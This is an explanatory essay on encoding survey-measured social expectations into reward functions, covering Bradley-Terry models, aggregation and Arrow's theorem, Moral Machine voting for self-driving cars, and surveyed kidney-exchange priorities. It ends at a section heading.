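# Turning social expectations into reward functions: how well survey preferences can be encoded, and what is lost

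## From survey answers to a reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a number called the reward. The designer has to decide what earns reward, and can use the score in a video game, but self-driving cars, chatbots and programmes that match kidney donors with patients have no ready-made score. For systems like these, researchers have sometimes asked a population what the system should do and tried to turn the answers into a quantity for the system to maximise. They have used votes on imagined car crashes, surveys about which patients should come first, ballots on how to share out money, questionnaires about videos and paired judgements of chatbot replies. Most of the difficulty lies in converting people's words, ticks and rankings into numbers.

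### The vocabulary, with a thermostat

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the basic terms with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current temperature, such as 65°F. The *action* is to turn the heater on or off. The *policy* is the rule the agent, here the thermostat, uses to choose an action in each state, such as "on below 70, otherwise off". The *reward* is 1 at each step when the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. At the start of training, the policy is more or less random and the temperature fluctuates. Over many attempts, the thermostat shifts towards the choices that brought more reward.

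What the agent maximises is the expected sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. This sum is the discounted return:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the room starts at 65°F, warms by one degree per step while the heater runs, and γ is 0.9. The first six rewards are then 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the return over those steps is 0.729 + 0.656 + 0.590, or about 1.98, compared with 0 for a policy that leaves the heater off.

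Chatbot training on human judgements uses the same terms but a simpler set-up. As Lambert describes it, the prompt is the state, the whole reply is the action, and the episode normally ends there, so discounting no longer applies. The larger change is that a *reward model* replaces the fixed rule about temperatures. This is a second model that developers train on human judgements to predict a score.

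The thermostat's reward leaves out the fuel bill. It also includes the figure 70, though nobody in the example asked the people in the room what temperature they wanted.

### Whose wishes count

A *social expectation* is what members of a population say a system should do, as measured by a survey, vote or rating. If the thermostat controls a single boiler for a block of flats, the social expectation is what the tenants say the boiler should do for the whole building. This differs from one tenant's wish to have her own flat at 75°F, which is about her own service. It also differs from a housing code that requires at least 64°F at night, which legally binds the landlord whatever the tenants think. The population can include people who never use the system, such as pedestrians who have views about how other people's cars should drive. A social expectation has no legal force of its own, and it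 can be unfair, since a majority of tenants may be content to let the top floor freeze.

The economists Korinek and Balwit (2022) make a related distinction in *Aligned with Whom?* between direct and social alignment. *Direct alignment* means that an AI system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of side effects on others. *Social alignment* means that it pursues goals consistent with society's, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. In their example, Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network and finds that it increases political polarisation. If this dismays him, direct alignment has failed because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he doesn't mind, the same code is doing what he wants, but social alignment has failed.

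A survey is one way to find out what the wider group wants, but it yields only *stated preferences*, which people give when asked. An observer infers *revealed preferences* from behaviour. A tenant may write 68°F on the form but turn the dial to 73°F every evening. She may be writing what she thinks is reasonable for the building and turning the dial when she is cold and tired, so neither figure is automatically her true preference.

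### Five steps, and a loss at each

Getting from the tenants to the boiler takes five steps, and the same five recur with cars, kidneys and chatbots.

The first step is to ask people what they want. A landlord might send tenants a form with a single question about what temperature the building should be. He learns nothing from tenants who don't reply, or about anything he left off the form, such as whether nights should differ from days. The next step is to model the answers, because the form yields one figure per tenant and the controller needs a value for every temperature it may meet. The landlord might assume that each tenant's discomfort grows evenly with distance from their preferred temperature, in either direction. That curve can't represent a tenant who minds cold far more than heat.

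The landlord then has to *aggregate* the answers, using a rule that turns many people's preferences into one ranking, score or choice. His rule might be to take the mean. If half the tenants say 64 and half say 76, the result is 70, which none of them chose.

An engineer now has to *encode* the result as an objective function, the quantity that the system maximises or minimises (a reward function does this job step by step in reinforcement learning). Discomfort in bedrooms is hard to measure with a sensor, so she uses the temperature from a hallway thermometer as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the wanted one. A better thermometer would narrow the gap between proxy and aim, but some expectations fit no single reward function, however good the sensors. Finally, the system has to *optimise*, and it can easily gain reward by exploiting any gap that remains. A controller that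 can heat the hallway separately will get the full reward while the top floor stays cold.

Korinek and Balwit divide delegation into three broader steps: determining the goal, conveying it and acting on it. They argue that social alignment is especially difficult at the first step, where there are many principals instead of one. Asking, modelling and aggregating are roughly the parts of that step. Anything lost there is hard to recover later, since an optimiser works only with the objective it receives.

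### What "people want safety" leaves open

A recent survey shows that public opinion can be clear and still be far from a usable reward. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) compared what people in Germany and the United States expect of AI moderation, the deliberate adjustment of a model's outputs. It surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024, using online panels with quotas for sex, age and political affiliation in the United States and for age, gender and region in Germany. Respondents rated four criteria from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). Accuracy meant consistently reliable information, safety meant measures against "illegal, dangerous, or harmful content", and bias mitigation meant efforts to find and reduce unfair treatment of groups. The fourth criterion, "aspirational imaginaries", meant that the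 AI encourages positive social values and shows society as it might be.

| Criterion | United States, mean (standard deviation) | Germany, mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | 6.02 (1.28) | 5.14 (1.66) |
| Safety | 5.65 (1.68) | 5.29 (1.75) |
| Bias mitigation | 5.54 (1.61) | 4.75 (1.71) |
| Aspirational imaginaries | 4.55 (1.78) | 4.43 (1.69) |

Respondents in both countries rated accuracy and safety highest, though in opposite order. With age, gender, politics, AI use and other traits held constant, Americans rated accuracy 0.82 points higher than Germans did, bias mitigation 0.65 higher and safety 0.26 higher. There was no detectable difference on aspirational imaginaries, which makes it less likely that Americans simply give higher ratings to everything. Women rated safety about half a point higher than men. All the measured traits together, including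 country, accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in safety ratings, so most of the disagreement about safety was between people whom those traits do not distinguish.

Respondents said how important each criterion was to them "when choosing AI-enabled services", which is close to asking what they want as consumers. The answers would not show whether someone might want strict safeguards on other people's chatbots but none on her own. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch treat the answers as preferences about how AI should be governed, which is a reasonable reading but a stretch. They also warn that the national differences may fade as AI use spreads, and that abstract descriptions and stated preferences are a limited guide to how people respond to actual systems.

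An engineer who accepts the finding and wants to put safety into a chatbot's reward must still decide what to measure. She could count replies that break a law, replies that a panel of raters calls dangerous, or injuries that follow from the advice, and each choice would produce a different chatbot. She also lacks a unit of harm, because the survey scale measures only how important people think safety is. Finally, she doesn't know how much accuracy people would give up to avoid one harmful reply.

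Using the average ratings as reward weights treats the importance of each criterion as a rate at which it can be traded against the others. Suppose a reply earns the accuracy rating if it is accurate and loses the safety rating if it is harmful, while a refusal scores zero. If a user asks for instructions to make a nerve agent, a correct set scores 6.02 − 5.65 = +0.37 with the American averages, so the chatbot does better by answering than by refusing. With the German averages, the same reply scores 5.14 − 5.29 = −0.15, so the chatbot refuses. No respondent in either country asked for this difference.

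The engineer also cannot reanalyse the data to find out how much of one criterion respondents would give up for more of another, because they rated each criterion separately and could give all four a 7. She would need questions that make them choose, such as whether they prefer a chatbot that refuses one legitimate medical question in twenty or one that answers them all but occasionally recommends a dangerous dose.

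### From choices to scores

People's choices between survey options carry less information than a reward function needs. An *ordinal* preference gives only the order, such as that a respondent prefers x to y. With a *cardinal* preference, the size of the gap also has meaning, so her step from y to x can be twice as large as her step from z to y. Rewards are cardinal because the agent adds them up.

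The standard bridge between the two is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, give as the usual assumption in chatbot training (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Each option x has a score r(x), and the chance that a rater prefers x to y is

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)}}$$

In this model, the chance that a person chooses x over y is the logistic function of r(x) − r(y). The chance is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, about 73 per cent when x scores 1 higher, and about 95 per cent when it scores 3 higher. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change these chances, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A developer collects many choices and looks for the scores that make those choices most probable.

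Inconsistency in raters' choices provides the information about how much better one option is than another. If a single rater picks x over y seven times in ten, it is fair to guess that she thinks x is somewhat better. When a developer pools many raters, the same 70 per cent can also arise from seventy people who are certain of x and thirty certain of y. The fitted reward gap between x and y is the same in both cases, but in the second it measures how many people are on each side rather than how strongly anyone feels.

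Dai and Fleisig separate two problems that this procedure handles at once. The first is generalisation. Raters see a small sample of replies, and the model has to score replies that nobody has rated. The second is aggregation, which means deciding whose preference prevails when raters differ. They argue that research on chatbot training has dealt almost exclusively with generalisation. Social choice theory, the study of voting and other ways of combining preferences, deals with aggregation, usually for a short, fixed list of options that every voter ranks in full.

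### One hundred people, three options

An invented example shows how much the result depends on the aggregation rule. A hundred people rank three policies, A, B and C, for a system. *Utility* here is a number for how much a person gains from a policy, and we assume for now that these numbers can be compared between people.

| Group | Ranking | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
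| 45 people | A, B, C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 30 people | B, C, A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 25 people | C, A, B | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

In majority votes, A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 55 to 45. This is a *majority cycle*, a pattern Condorcet described in 1785, and no option beats both of the others. A reward function cannot represent it, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

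The *Borda count* gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second, so its total is the number of times respondents ranked it above another option. A gets 115 points, B 105 and C 80, so A wins.

A Bradley-Terry model that pools these hundred people cannot match all three of their pairwise preferences. If it matched the 70 per cent who prefer A to B and the 75 per cent who prefer B to C, it would predict that 87.5 per cent prefer A to C, but only 45 per cent do. If raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are a compromise that ranks A first, B second and C third. This is the Borda order, and Dai and Fleisig note that pooled reward models are known to produce it.

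A *social welfare function* instead combines people's utilities into one number for each option. Korinek and Balwit describe the two best-known forms. The utilitarian form adds up everybody's utility, which here gives C 28, A 11.5 and B 10.5. C wins because 25 people care about it a great deal and the rest lose little. The other form, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, is based only on the utility of the worst-off person. Here the options tie under that form, because each leaves somebody at 0.

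### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed around 1950 that there is little room for a voting rule that avoids both the cycle and the blindness to strength of feeling. He proved that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking can meet all of his conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists them. The rule must handle any coherent set of individual rankings (Unrestricted Domain). If everybody prefers one option to another, the group must too (Weak Pareto). No single person's strict preferences may always prevail (Non-Dictatorship). The group's comparison of two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two (Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives). An earlier version of the entry spells out a further requirement, that the result always be an ordering and never a cycle.

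Two of the failures occur with the hundred people. Majority voting breaks the last requirement, and the Borda count breaks Independence. The Borda count places A above C by 115 points to 80, but if B drops out of the ballot, C beats A by 55 to 45, although nobody has changed their mind about A or C.

Korinek and Balwit respond that a system could follow only the comparisons on which nearly everybody agrees, such as that saving lives is good, and leave the rest open. They call the result a partial ordering, and it is probably the most accurate summary of what many surveys find. But it is awkward to use as a reward, because a reward function assigns a number to every option and so ranks even pairs on which people never agreed. Moreover, no comparison has the support of more than 75 of the hundred people.

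The other response is to use more information. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call this the most promising escape from Arrow's result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen similarly took the theorem to show that ordinal preferences are not enough for satisfactory social choices.

Cardinal information relaxes Arrow's Independence condition, under which the comparison between A and C can depend only on who ranks which higher. The sum of utilities also depends only on people's utilities for A and C, but it counts their sizes. If the 25 people's utility for C falls from 1 to 0.2, nobody's ranking changes, but C's total drops from 28 to 8 and A wins, which Arrow's condition forbids. The sum meets his other requirements: it accepts any utilities, respects unanimity, has no dictator and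 never produces a cycle.

Adding up utilities requires that one person's be comparable with another's. Arrow, quoted in an older version of the encyclopedia's entry, thought that such comparison "has no meaning". Sen replied that a planner may be justified in using it. In the example, suppose the utilities of the 25 are all divided by five, so that they run from 0 to 0.2 like everyone else's. Each of those people keeps the same ranking and the same relative gaps between options, but the totals are now 10.5 for B, 9.5 for A and 8 for C, so B wins.

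A rating survey has much the same effect as this division, even though nobody decides on it. Suppose the hundred people score the options from 1 to 7, and each gives 7 to the best, 1 to the worst and, to the middle option, the whole number nearest to where it falls between them. The averages are 4.15 for B, 3.95 for A and 3.40 for C. C matters to 25 of these people five times as much as anything matters to the others, but they can't show this because the scale stops at 7.

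## Self-driving cars and the Moral Machine votes

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) used a website to ask millions of people what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. Visitors saw a car with failed brakes that could either stay on course or swerve, killing a different group in each case, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one crash, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. Each session had 13 crashes. The site ran in ten languages and gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

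The crashes differed in nine ways. Six were characteristics of the victims: humans or pets, many or few, young or elderly, women or men, fit or unfit, high or low in social status. The other three were whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. Doctors, criminals and pregnant women also appeared, mostly to make the game less repetitive.

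Because one crash could mix several factors, Awad and colleagues estimated each factor's average effect across all combinations of the others. The chance of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing elderly ones. Sparing one group meant killing the other, so visitors spared the young roughly three times in four. Visitors also strongly preferred to spare humans over animals and more lives over fewer. They had weaker but clear preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people.

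These are averages over people who chose to visit the site, and they hide differences between regions. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by preference. The preference for the young was much weaker in the "Eastern" cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the "Southern" one, which includes Latin America. The results also conflict with the only official guidelines at the time, in which Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed in 2017 to prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues say governments should expect a backlash when a car sacrifices a child, but they do not say governments should give way to the public on this.

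### Twenty-three weights

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) turned an earlier set of these votes into a decision rule for a self-driving car. The set contained 18,254,285 pairwise comparisons by 1,303,778 voters, or about 14 each.

The researchers first described each outcome with 23 numbers. Twenty count the characters of each type (man, woman, female doctor, dog and so on), one records whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, one records whether they are crossing legally, and one gives the total number of characters.

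They then fitted a separate model to each voter. The model gives her a weight for every feature, and an outcome's score is the weighted sum of its features, written β·x. Her choices also have a random element, so the chance that she prefers outcome x to outcome z is

$$P(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is the *Thurstone-Mosteller model*, a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model that uses a normal curve in place of the logistic one. If x scores 1 higher than z, she picks x about 84 per cent of the time, and if it scores 2 higher, about 98 per cent. The fitted weights are those that make her actual clicks most probable.

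Because a car about to crash has no time to run 1.3 million voters' models, Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the voters' weights in advance to get one summary model with 23 weights. In an emergency, the car would use this model to score each outcome still open to it and choose the one with the highest score. They meant it to be used only when the car cannot avoid the dilemma by technical means and the law doesn't settle it.

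### How an average replaces the vote

Nobody votes at the moment of the crash, and nobody has to choose between majority, Borda and other rules for counting votes. Noothigattu and colleagues justify this with a property called *swap-dominance*. Outcome a swap-dominates outcome b if every ranking that puts a above b has at least as many supporters as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. With three outcomes, at least as many people must hold the order a, b, c as hold b, a, c, and the same must be true of the other two pairs of rankings.

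Most familiar voting rules, including the Borda count, treat all voters alike, treat all options alike and never harm an option because a voter ranked it higher. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that if a swap-dominates b, any such rule can elect b only in a tie with a. They also prove that in a Thurstone-Mosteller model the outcome with the highest average score swap-dominates all the others. The random element has the same spread for every outcome, so a higher-scoring outcome is always more likely to rank ahead of a lower-scoring one than behind it. The car can therefore pick the outcome with the highest average score, which all these rules would accept as a winner.

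The problem from the case of the hundred people and three policies, where different rules chose different winners, remains, but it now arises earlier, when the voters are averaged into one model. A single set of weights with random variation describes a population in which everybody has the same underlying scores and differs only by chance, so majority cycles cannot occur. People who would always spare the child and people who would always defer to the elderly are averaged together before the theorem applies. The theorem guarantees that the voting rules agree when applied to this summary model, but the model may not reflect the voters' preferences.

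An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 60 of 100 voters score outcome A higher than B by 1, and the other 40 score B higher by 2. The average gap is 0.2 in favour of B, so the car chooses B. If the hundred individual models voted instead, about 50 of the 60 and one of the 40 would pick A, and A would win by 51 to 49. The 40 win in the average because their weights are larger. A voter's weights are large when her clicks follow a consistent pattern, which is weak evidence that she cares more.

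### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues tested how well they could fit individual models by simulating voters whose true weights they knew. With 20 voters, ten features and five outcomes to choose from, the fitted models produced the same winner as the true weights in 84.3 per cent of cases when each voter had answered 30 comparisons, and in 92.4 per cent when each had answered 100. Doubling the number of features to 20 reduced the agreement at 30 comparisons to 74.6 per cent.

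The real voters had answered about 14 comparisons on 23 features, a harder problem than any of these. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 may be too few. With so few answers, many different sets of weights will usually predict every one of a voter's choices correctly, and doubling all the weights then improves the fit further. The size of a voter's weights therefore depends on where the fitting procedure stops, and larger weights count for more in the average. A large electorate does help, because random errors in different voters' models partly cancel. In the simulation, going from 20 to 40 voters raised accuracy at 30 comparisons from 84.3 to 89.3 per cent.

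The best-looking results come from the Moral Machine data. On 3,000 test dilemmas, the summary model chose the same outcome as a simulated vote in 98.2 per cent of cases with two outcomes and 95.1 per cent of cases with ten. To simulate the vote, Noothigattu and colleagues drew voters at random, drew a ranking from each one's fitted model and took the Borda winner. The summary model and the simulated vote therefore rest on the same fitted models, and could agree just as often if those models misdescribed the voters. The result does show that averaging loses little, at least on dilemmas like these, so my invented hundred voters must be an unusual case.

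The researchers could not compare the car's choices with a real vote because the 1.3 million visitors had never all voted on the same crash. Each judged a different handful of randomly generated crashes, so nobody knows what all of them would choose in a new one. For a rough check, the researchers could have asked a few thousand new visitors to vote on the same fifty crashes and counted how often the majority agreed with the car.

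Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, tested predictions against real answers. They took the first 13 decisions of ten thousand Moral Machine respondents, fitted models to eight decisions from each person in samples of this group, and predicted the other five. Their model assumes that members of a group draw their weights from a common distribution, so one person's answers help predict another's. Its predictions improved as the sample grew from 4 people to 128, while those of a model that treated each person separately did not improve.

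Asking each person more questions also helps. Noothigattu and colleagues report that in a related project with a food charity in Pittsburgh, many participants answered up to 100 comparisons, and models of their preferences predicted about 90 per cent of their choices. Both results concern individual answers, so the collective choice remains untested.

### Reinforcement learning from two raters

Unlike the voting-based system, *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a driving policy on human judgements. The policy takes over from the car's normal software when braking can no longer prevent a collision, and either keeps the car on course or swerves left or right. Its input is 40 numbers describing the situation, such as the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction.

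Human raters saw pairs of driving sequences and said which was more ethically appropriate. A Bradley-Terry reward model learned to predict their choices. The policy's reward combined this model's score, weighted at 70 per cent, with a fixed safety reward, weighted at 30 per cent. Each scenario ended after one decision, so no decision involved trading a small risk now against a larger one later.

Mbrice and colleagues wrote 200 collision scenarios, kept 40 for testing and scored the policy against two ethical framings. In the *utilitarian* framing, the correct action is the one that hits the fewest pedestrians. In the *Kantian* framing, it is always to stay on course, because swerving into someone uses that person as a means to save others. A policy can therefore score perfectly on the Kantian framing by staying on course without using any information about the scenario. Mbrice and colleagues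 acknowledge this and use the Kantian framing only to check that the training works.

In the utilitarian framing, the policy trained on human judgements chose the correct action in 17 of 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent). When the researchers trained directly on the environment's reward instead, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. They conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over minimising casualties and that the policy learned this preference faithfully.

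Two raters are weak evidence for this conclusion. Both came from a college population, and Mbrice and colleagues say that the finding applies only to this pair. They also kept no statistics on agreement among the people who applied the rules for correct actions.

One problem with this explanation is that the utilitarian labels count only pedestrians. A car that kills its passenger to spare everybody on the road is usually correct by that standard, so self-sacrifice alone should not have lowered the policy's score much. The policy lost marks because it never swerved left, which was correct in half of the 200 scenarios. A program that always swerved left would have scored 50 per cent on the full set. Mbrice and colleagues also suggest that the raters were reluctant to redirect harm, but neither this reluctance nor an admiration for sacrifice would explain why the policy swerved right but never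 left.

The reward model may instead have overfitted a small and noisy set of judgements, which is how Mbrice and colleagues describe their own training curves. To show that the policy had learned what the raters wanted, they would need to compare it with the raters' judgements on new scenarios, but the 42.5 per cent measures agreement with the written rules. The 90.3 per cent isn't quite comparable either, because it is the peak of a training curve, and no whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives that percentage.

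### Approving of a car and buying one

Even a perfect record of what people think a car should do would leave out whether they would get into it. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, put both questions to Americans in six online surveys. Their main results were these:

| Question | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 182 | 76% said yes |
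| How likely are you to buy a car that minimises casualties, if it would sacrifice you and a family member? | 259 | median 19 out of 100 |
| How likely are you to buy a car that protects its passengers at any cost? | the same 259 | median 50 out of 100 |
| How likely are you to buy a self-driving car if the government requires it to minimise casualties? | 393 | median 21 out of 100 |
| How likely are you to buy one without such a rule? | the same 393 | median 59 out of 100 |

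Only 23 per cent of respondents supported sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but support rose with the number of lives at stake. Support fell when respondents imagined a relative in the car, but it did not disappear. In another of the surveys, 267 people divided 100 points between different kinds of car. A car that kills its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but 33 as a car to buy.

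Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because everyone would like the others to drive the self-sacrificing car. A law is the usual remedy, but respondents didn't want one. When they rated from 0 to 100 whether the law should enforce the sacrifice, the average was below the midpoint in every scenario.

A designer therefore has at least three answers to choose from. The approval rating comes closest to a social expectation, since it concerns how cars should treat everybody on the road. The buying answer is about a person's own car, like the tenant's preference for keeping her own flat at 75°F. I would give it no weight when ranking outcomes by how good they are, but it matters a great deal for predicting whether people will buy the cars, which can't save lives if they go unsold.

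A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Bonnefon and colleagues cite an estimate that self-driving cars could eliminate up to 90 per cent of accidents. Suppose that 1,000 people a year die on the roads, that 59 per cent of drivers switch to self-driving cars without the rule but only 21 per cent with it, and that deaths fall in proportion. Annual deaths would then fall to 469 without the rule and to 811 with it. Only 21 of the 811 would die in crashes of self-driving cars, so even a flawless rule for dilemmas could not make up the difference. The 59 and 21 per cent figures are median survey answers, not sales figures, and respondents gave them just after reading about a car that would kill them. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that attitudes this early in a public debate may not last.

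The respondents' views on the law are harder to set aside, because they too are about what should happen to everyone. A designer who encodes "minimise casualties" in every car follows the public's view of what is moral but overrides its view of what the state should impose. Letting each owner choose respects the public's view of the law but overrides its moral view, because most owners would probably choose cars that protect their passengers.

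Approval answers are also weak evidence of the goals behind them. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained one version of a language model to maximise its own payoff and another to balance self-interest against doing what would be right if everybody did it. Both versions endorsed saving more lives in these dilemmas, so their approval ratings alone would not have distinguished them. But only the self-interested version became less willing to buy the car when family members would be at risk.

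### Opinion and moral truth

Even if the votes were accurate and everybody agreed on which question to ask, LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, would object to using them to judge whether a car behaves ethically. A score for agreement with survey answers measures how closely the car matches a set of people on average. Researchers who treat that score as a measure of ethics are using opinion as a proxy for moral facts, but it isn't true that a car ought to spare the executive just because most people would.

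LaCroix adds that dilemmas are especially unsuited to the job because they have no right answer by design, so they cannot supply an answer key. Philosophers use them to provoke intuitions, then change a detail to see which intuitions shift. Philippa Foot introduced the runaway trolley in 1967 in a discussion of abortion. Most people think it permissible to divert a trolley from five people towards one, but not to push someone in front of it to save the five. Philosophers want to explain this difference.

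Noothigattu and colleagues observe that ethicists have argued for centuries without producing principles a programmer could use, and propose aggregating people's opinions instead. They could defend this by comparing it to an election, which doesn't need a true winner before the votes are counted. If the people who will share the roads with these cars settle the rule by a fair procedure, the rule can be legitimate even if there are no moral facts, or none that anybody can agree on.

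LaCroix considers a similar reply from someone who believes there are no objective moral facts. He concedes that survey data may well be the best available measure of what is socially acceptable, but objects that researchers often present it as more than that.

I think the reply works as a defence of voting in general but doesn't justify this particular vote, partly because Noothigattu and colleagues don't rely on it consistently. They also quote a suggestion by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and others that combining many people's views could produce a morally better system than any individual, because personal moral mistakes cancel out. But people can make moral mistakes only if there is a correct answer, and the appeal to procedure was supposed to avoid assuming one.

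The procedure also has to be fair. Anyone with an internet connection could play the Moral Machine game, so its voters were self-selected. Noothigattu and colleagues say that its original purpose was to understand how people make such decisions, and that the idea of using the data to automate them came later. The Pittsburgh food project has a much better claim to fairness, because its voters were donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and staff, who knew the work and had a stake in where the food went.

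### Outside the thirteen crashes

Visitors to the Moral Machine knew exactly who would die. A real car has only estimates, which neither the survey by Bonnefon and colleagues nor the voting-based system includes. Bonnefon and colleagues ask, for example, whether a car should swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcyclist, given that its passenger is more likely to survive the impact than the rider is. To answer with the 23 weights, a designer would have to decide how to weigh a risk of death against a certain death. She might assume that a 10 per cent chance of killing ten people is as bad as killing one for certain. That may be reasonable, but the assumption doesn't come from the visitors' votes. The weights also don't cover injuries, since every victim in the game dies.

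Most of the moral choices a car makes may not look like dilemmas. Azim Shariff, one of the Moral Machine researchers, gave Inside Science the example of where a car positions itself on the road. A small shift changes the risks to cyclists and passengers too little for anyone to notice on a single journey, but over millions or billions of journeys it determines whether more cyclists or more passengers die. He calls this the "statistical trolley problem". A reward for ordinary driving would have to set this trade-off at every step, whereas the voting-based system and the Ethical Decision Head are used only once a crash is unavoidable.

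Ordinary software failures matter too. LaCroix recalls the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car struck in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across the street. A better ranking of victims would not have saved her, because the software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and another object, and it made no allowance for jaywalkers.

Visitors also had no way to say that the car shouldn't be making some of these distinctions. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) gave about half of their British and American respondents the usual forced choice and gave the rest a third option, to treat both groups equally. When the choice was between men and women, 87.7 per cent of the forced-choice respondents saved the women, but 97.9 per cent of those offered the third option took it. In a further survey, 89.9 per cent preferred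 a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considers age, gender and status.

The "treat equally" option might have been popular because it does not mention killing. Bigman and Gray tested this by rewording the option to say that the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Between 84 and 93 per cent of respondents still chose it for gender, fitness and status. Some may have given the answer that sounds best, but so may some players of the original game.

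In the voting-based system, someone who wants the car to ignore gender, but saves the woman when forced to choose, produces the same data as someone who thinks women's lives are worth more. Her model gives gender a weight when she wanted that weight to be zero, and more votes of the same kind would only make the estimate of the wrong weight more precise. A designer could delete the features that people reject, which would also remove the need to guess a stranger's profession. The designer would have to think harder about whether to delete jaywalking, because 53.1 per cent of respondents still wanted the car to favour people who were obeying the law.

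## Kidney exchange and surveyed patient priorities

Many people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who would give them one but is medically incompatible. A kidney exchange lets such pairs trade. The donor in the first pair gives to the patient in the second, and the second donor gives to the first patient. Three or four pairs can also trade in a loop. Surgeons perform all the transplants in a loop at the same time, so that no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney. A large pool contains too many combinations for a person to search, so exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and elsewhere use an algorithm to choose the matches.

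This algorithm is an optimiser, so unlike a reinforcement learner, it does not train a policy by trial and error. Somebody assigns a weight to each possible transplant, and each time the algorithm runs, it searches the current pool of pairs for the set of loops with the highest total weight. Surveyed values can therefore go directly into the objective, and a simulation can show which patients gain or lose as a result.

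### Which facts about a patient may count

A committee sets the weights in the US national exchange. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried to get them from the public instead. They began by asking 100 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to name four attributes that a kidney policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Visitors to the Moral Machine were never asked what should matter at all.

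Age received 80 mentions in favour and 10 against. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, received 53 and 5, and general health unrelated to kidney disease received 44 and 9. Having dependents came fourth, with 18 and 5. The researchers kept the first three.

This screening kept race out of the patient profiles, so the weights could not directly reflect racial bias. But it was crude. The instructions mentioned age as an example, which Freedman and colleagues say probably inflated the number of people who listed it. People listed only what came to mind, so the low figure for dependents doesn't mean the other 82 objected to considering them. An attribute also needed only more supporters than opponents, so people in the next survey who thought age should be irrelevant still had to choose between a young patient and an old one.

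### From 8,092 choices to eight weights

For that survey, the researchers gave each attribute two concrete values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, before diagnosis had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. These values make eight profiles and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people saw all 28 pairs and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney.

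Freedman and colleagues pooled the 8,092 answers and fitted a Bradley-Terry model. In their version, each patient has a positive weight (the exponential of the score r used earlier), and the chance that a respondent picks one patient over another is the first patient's weight divided by the sum of the two weights.

The table gives the fitted weights, along with a second set that the researchers used later to test whether the exact sizes mattered.

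| Age | Drinking | Other health | Fitted weight | Evenly spaced weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | healthy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30 | frequent | healthy | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70 | rare | healthy | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30 | frequent | cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70 | rare | cancer in remission | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70 | frequent | healthy | 0.011 | 0.994 |
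| 70 | frequent | cancer in remission | 0.003 | 0.993 |

Heavy drinking lowered a patient's priority more than cancer did. Based on the top two weights, respondents would pick the higher-weighted patient over the other about 81 per cent of the time. Freedman and colleagues point out that this does not make saving that patient four times as important.

### Why only the order mattered

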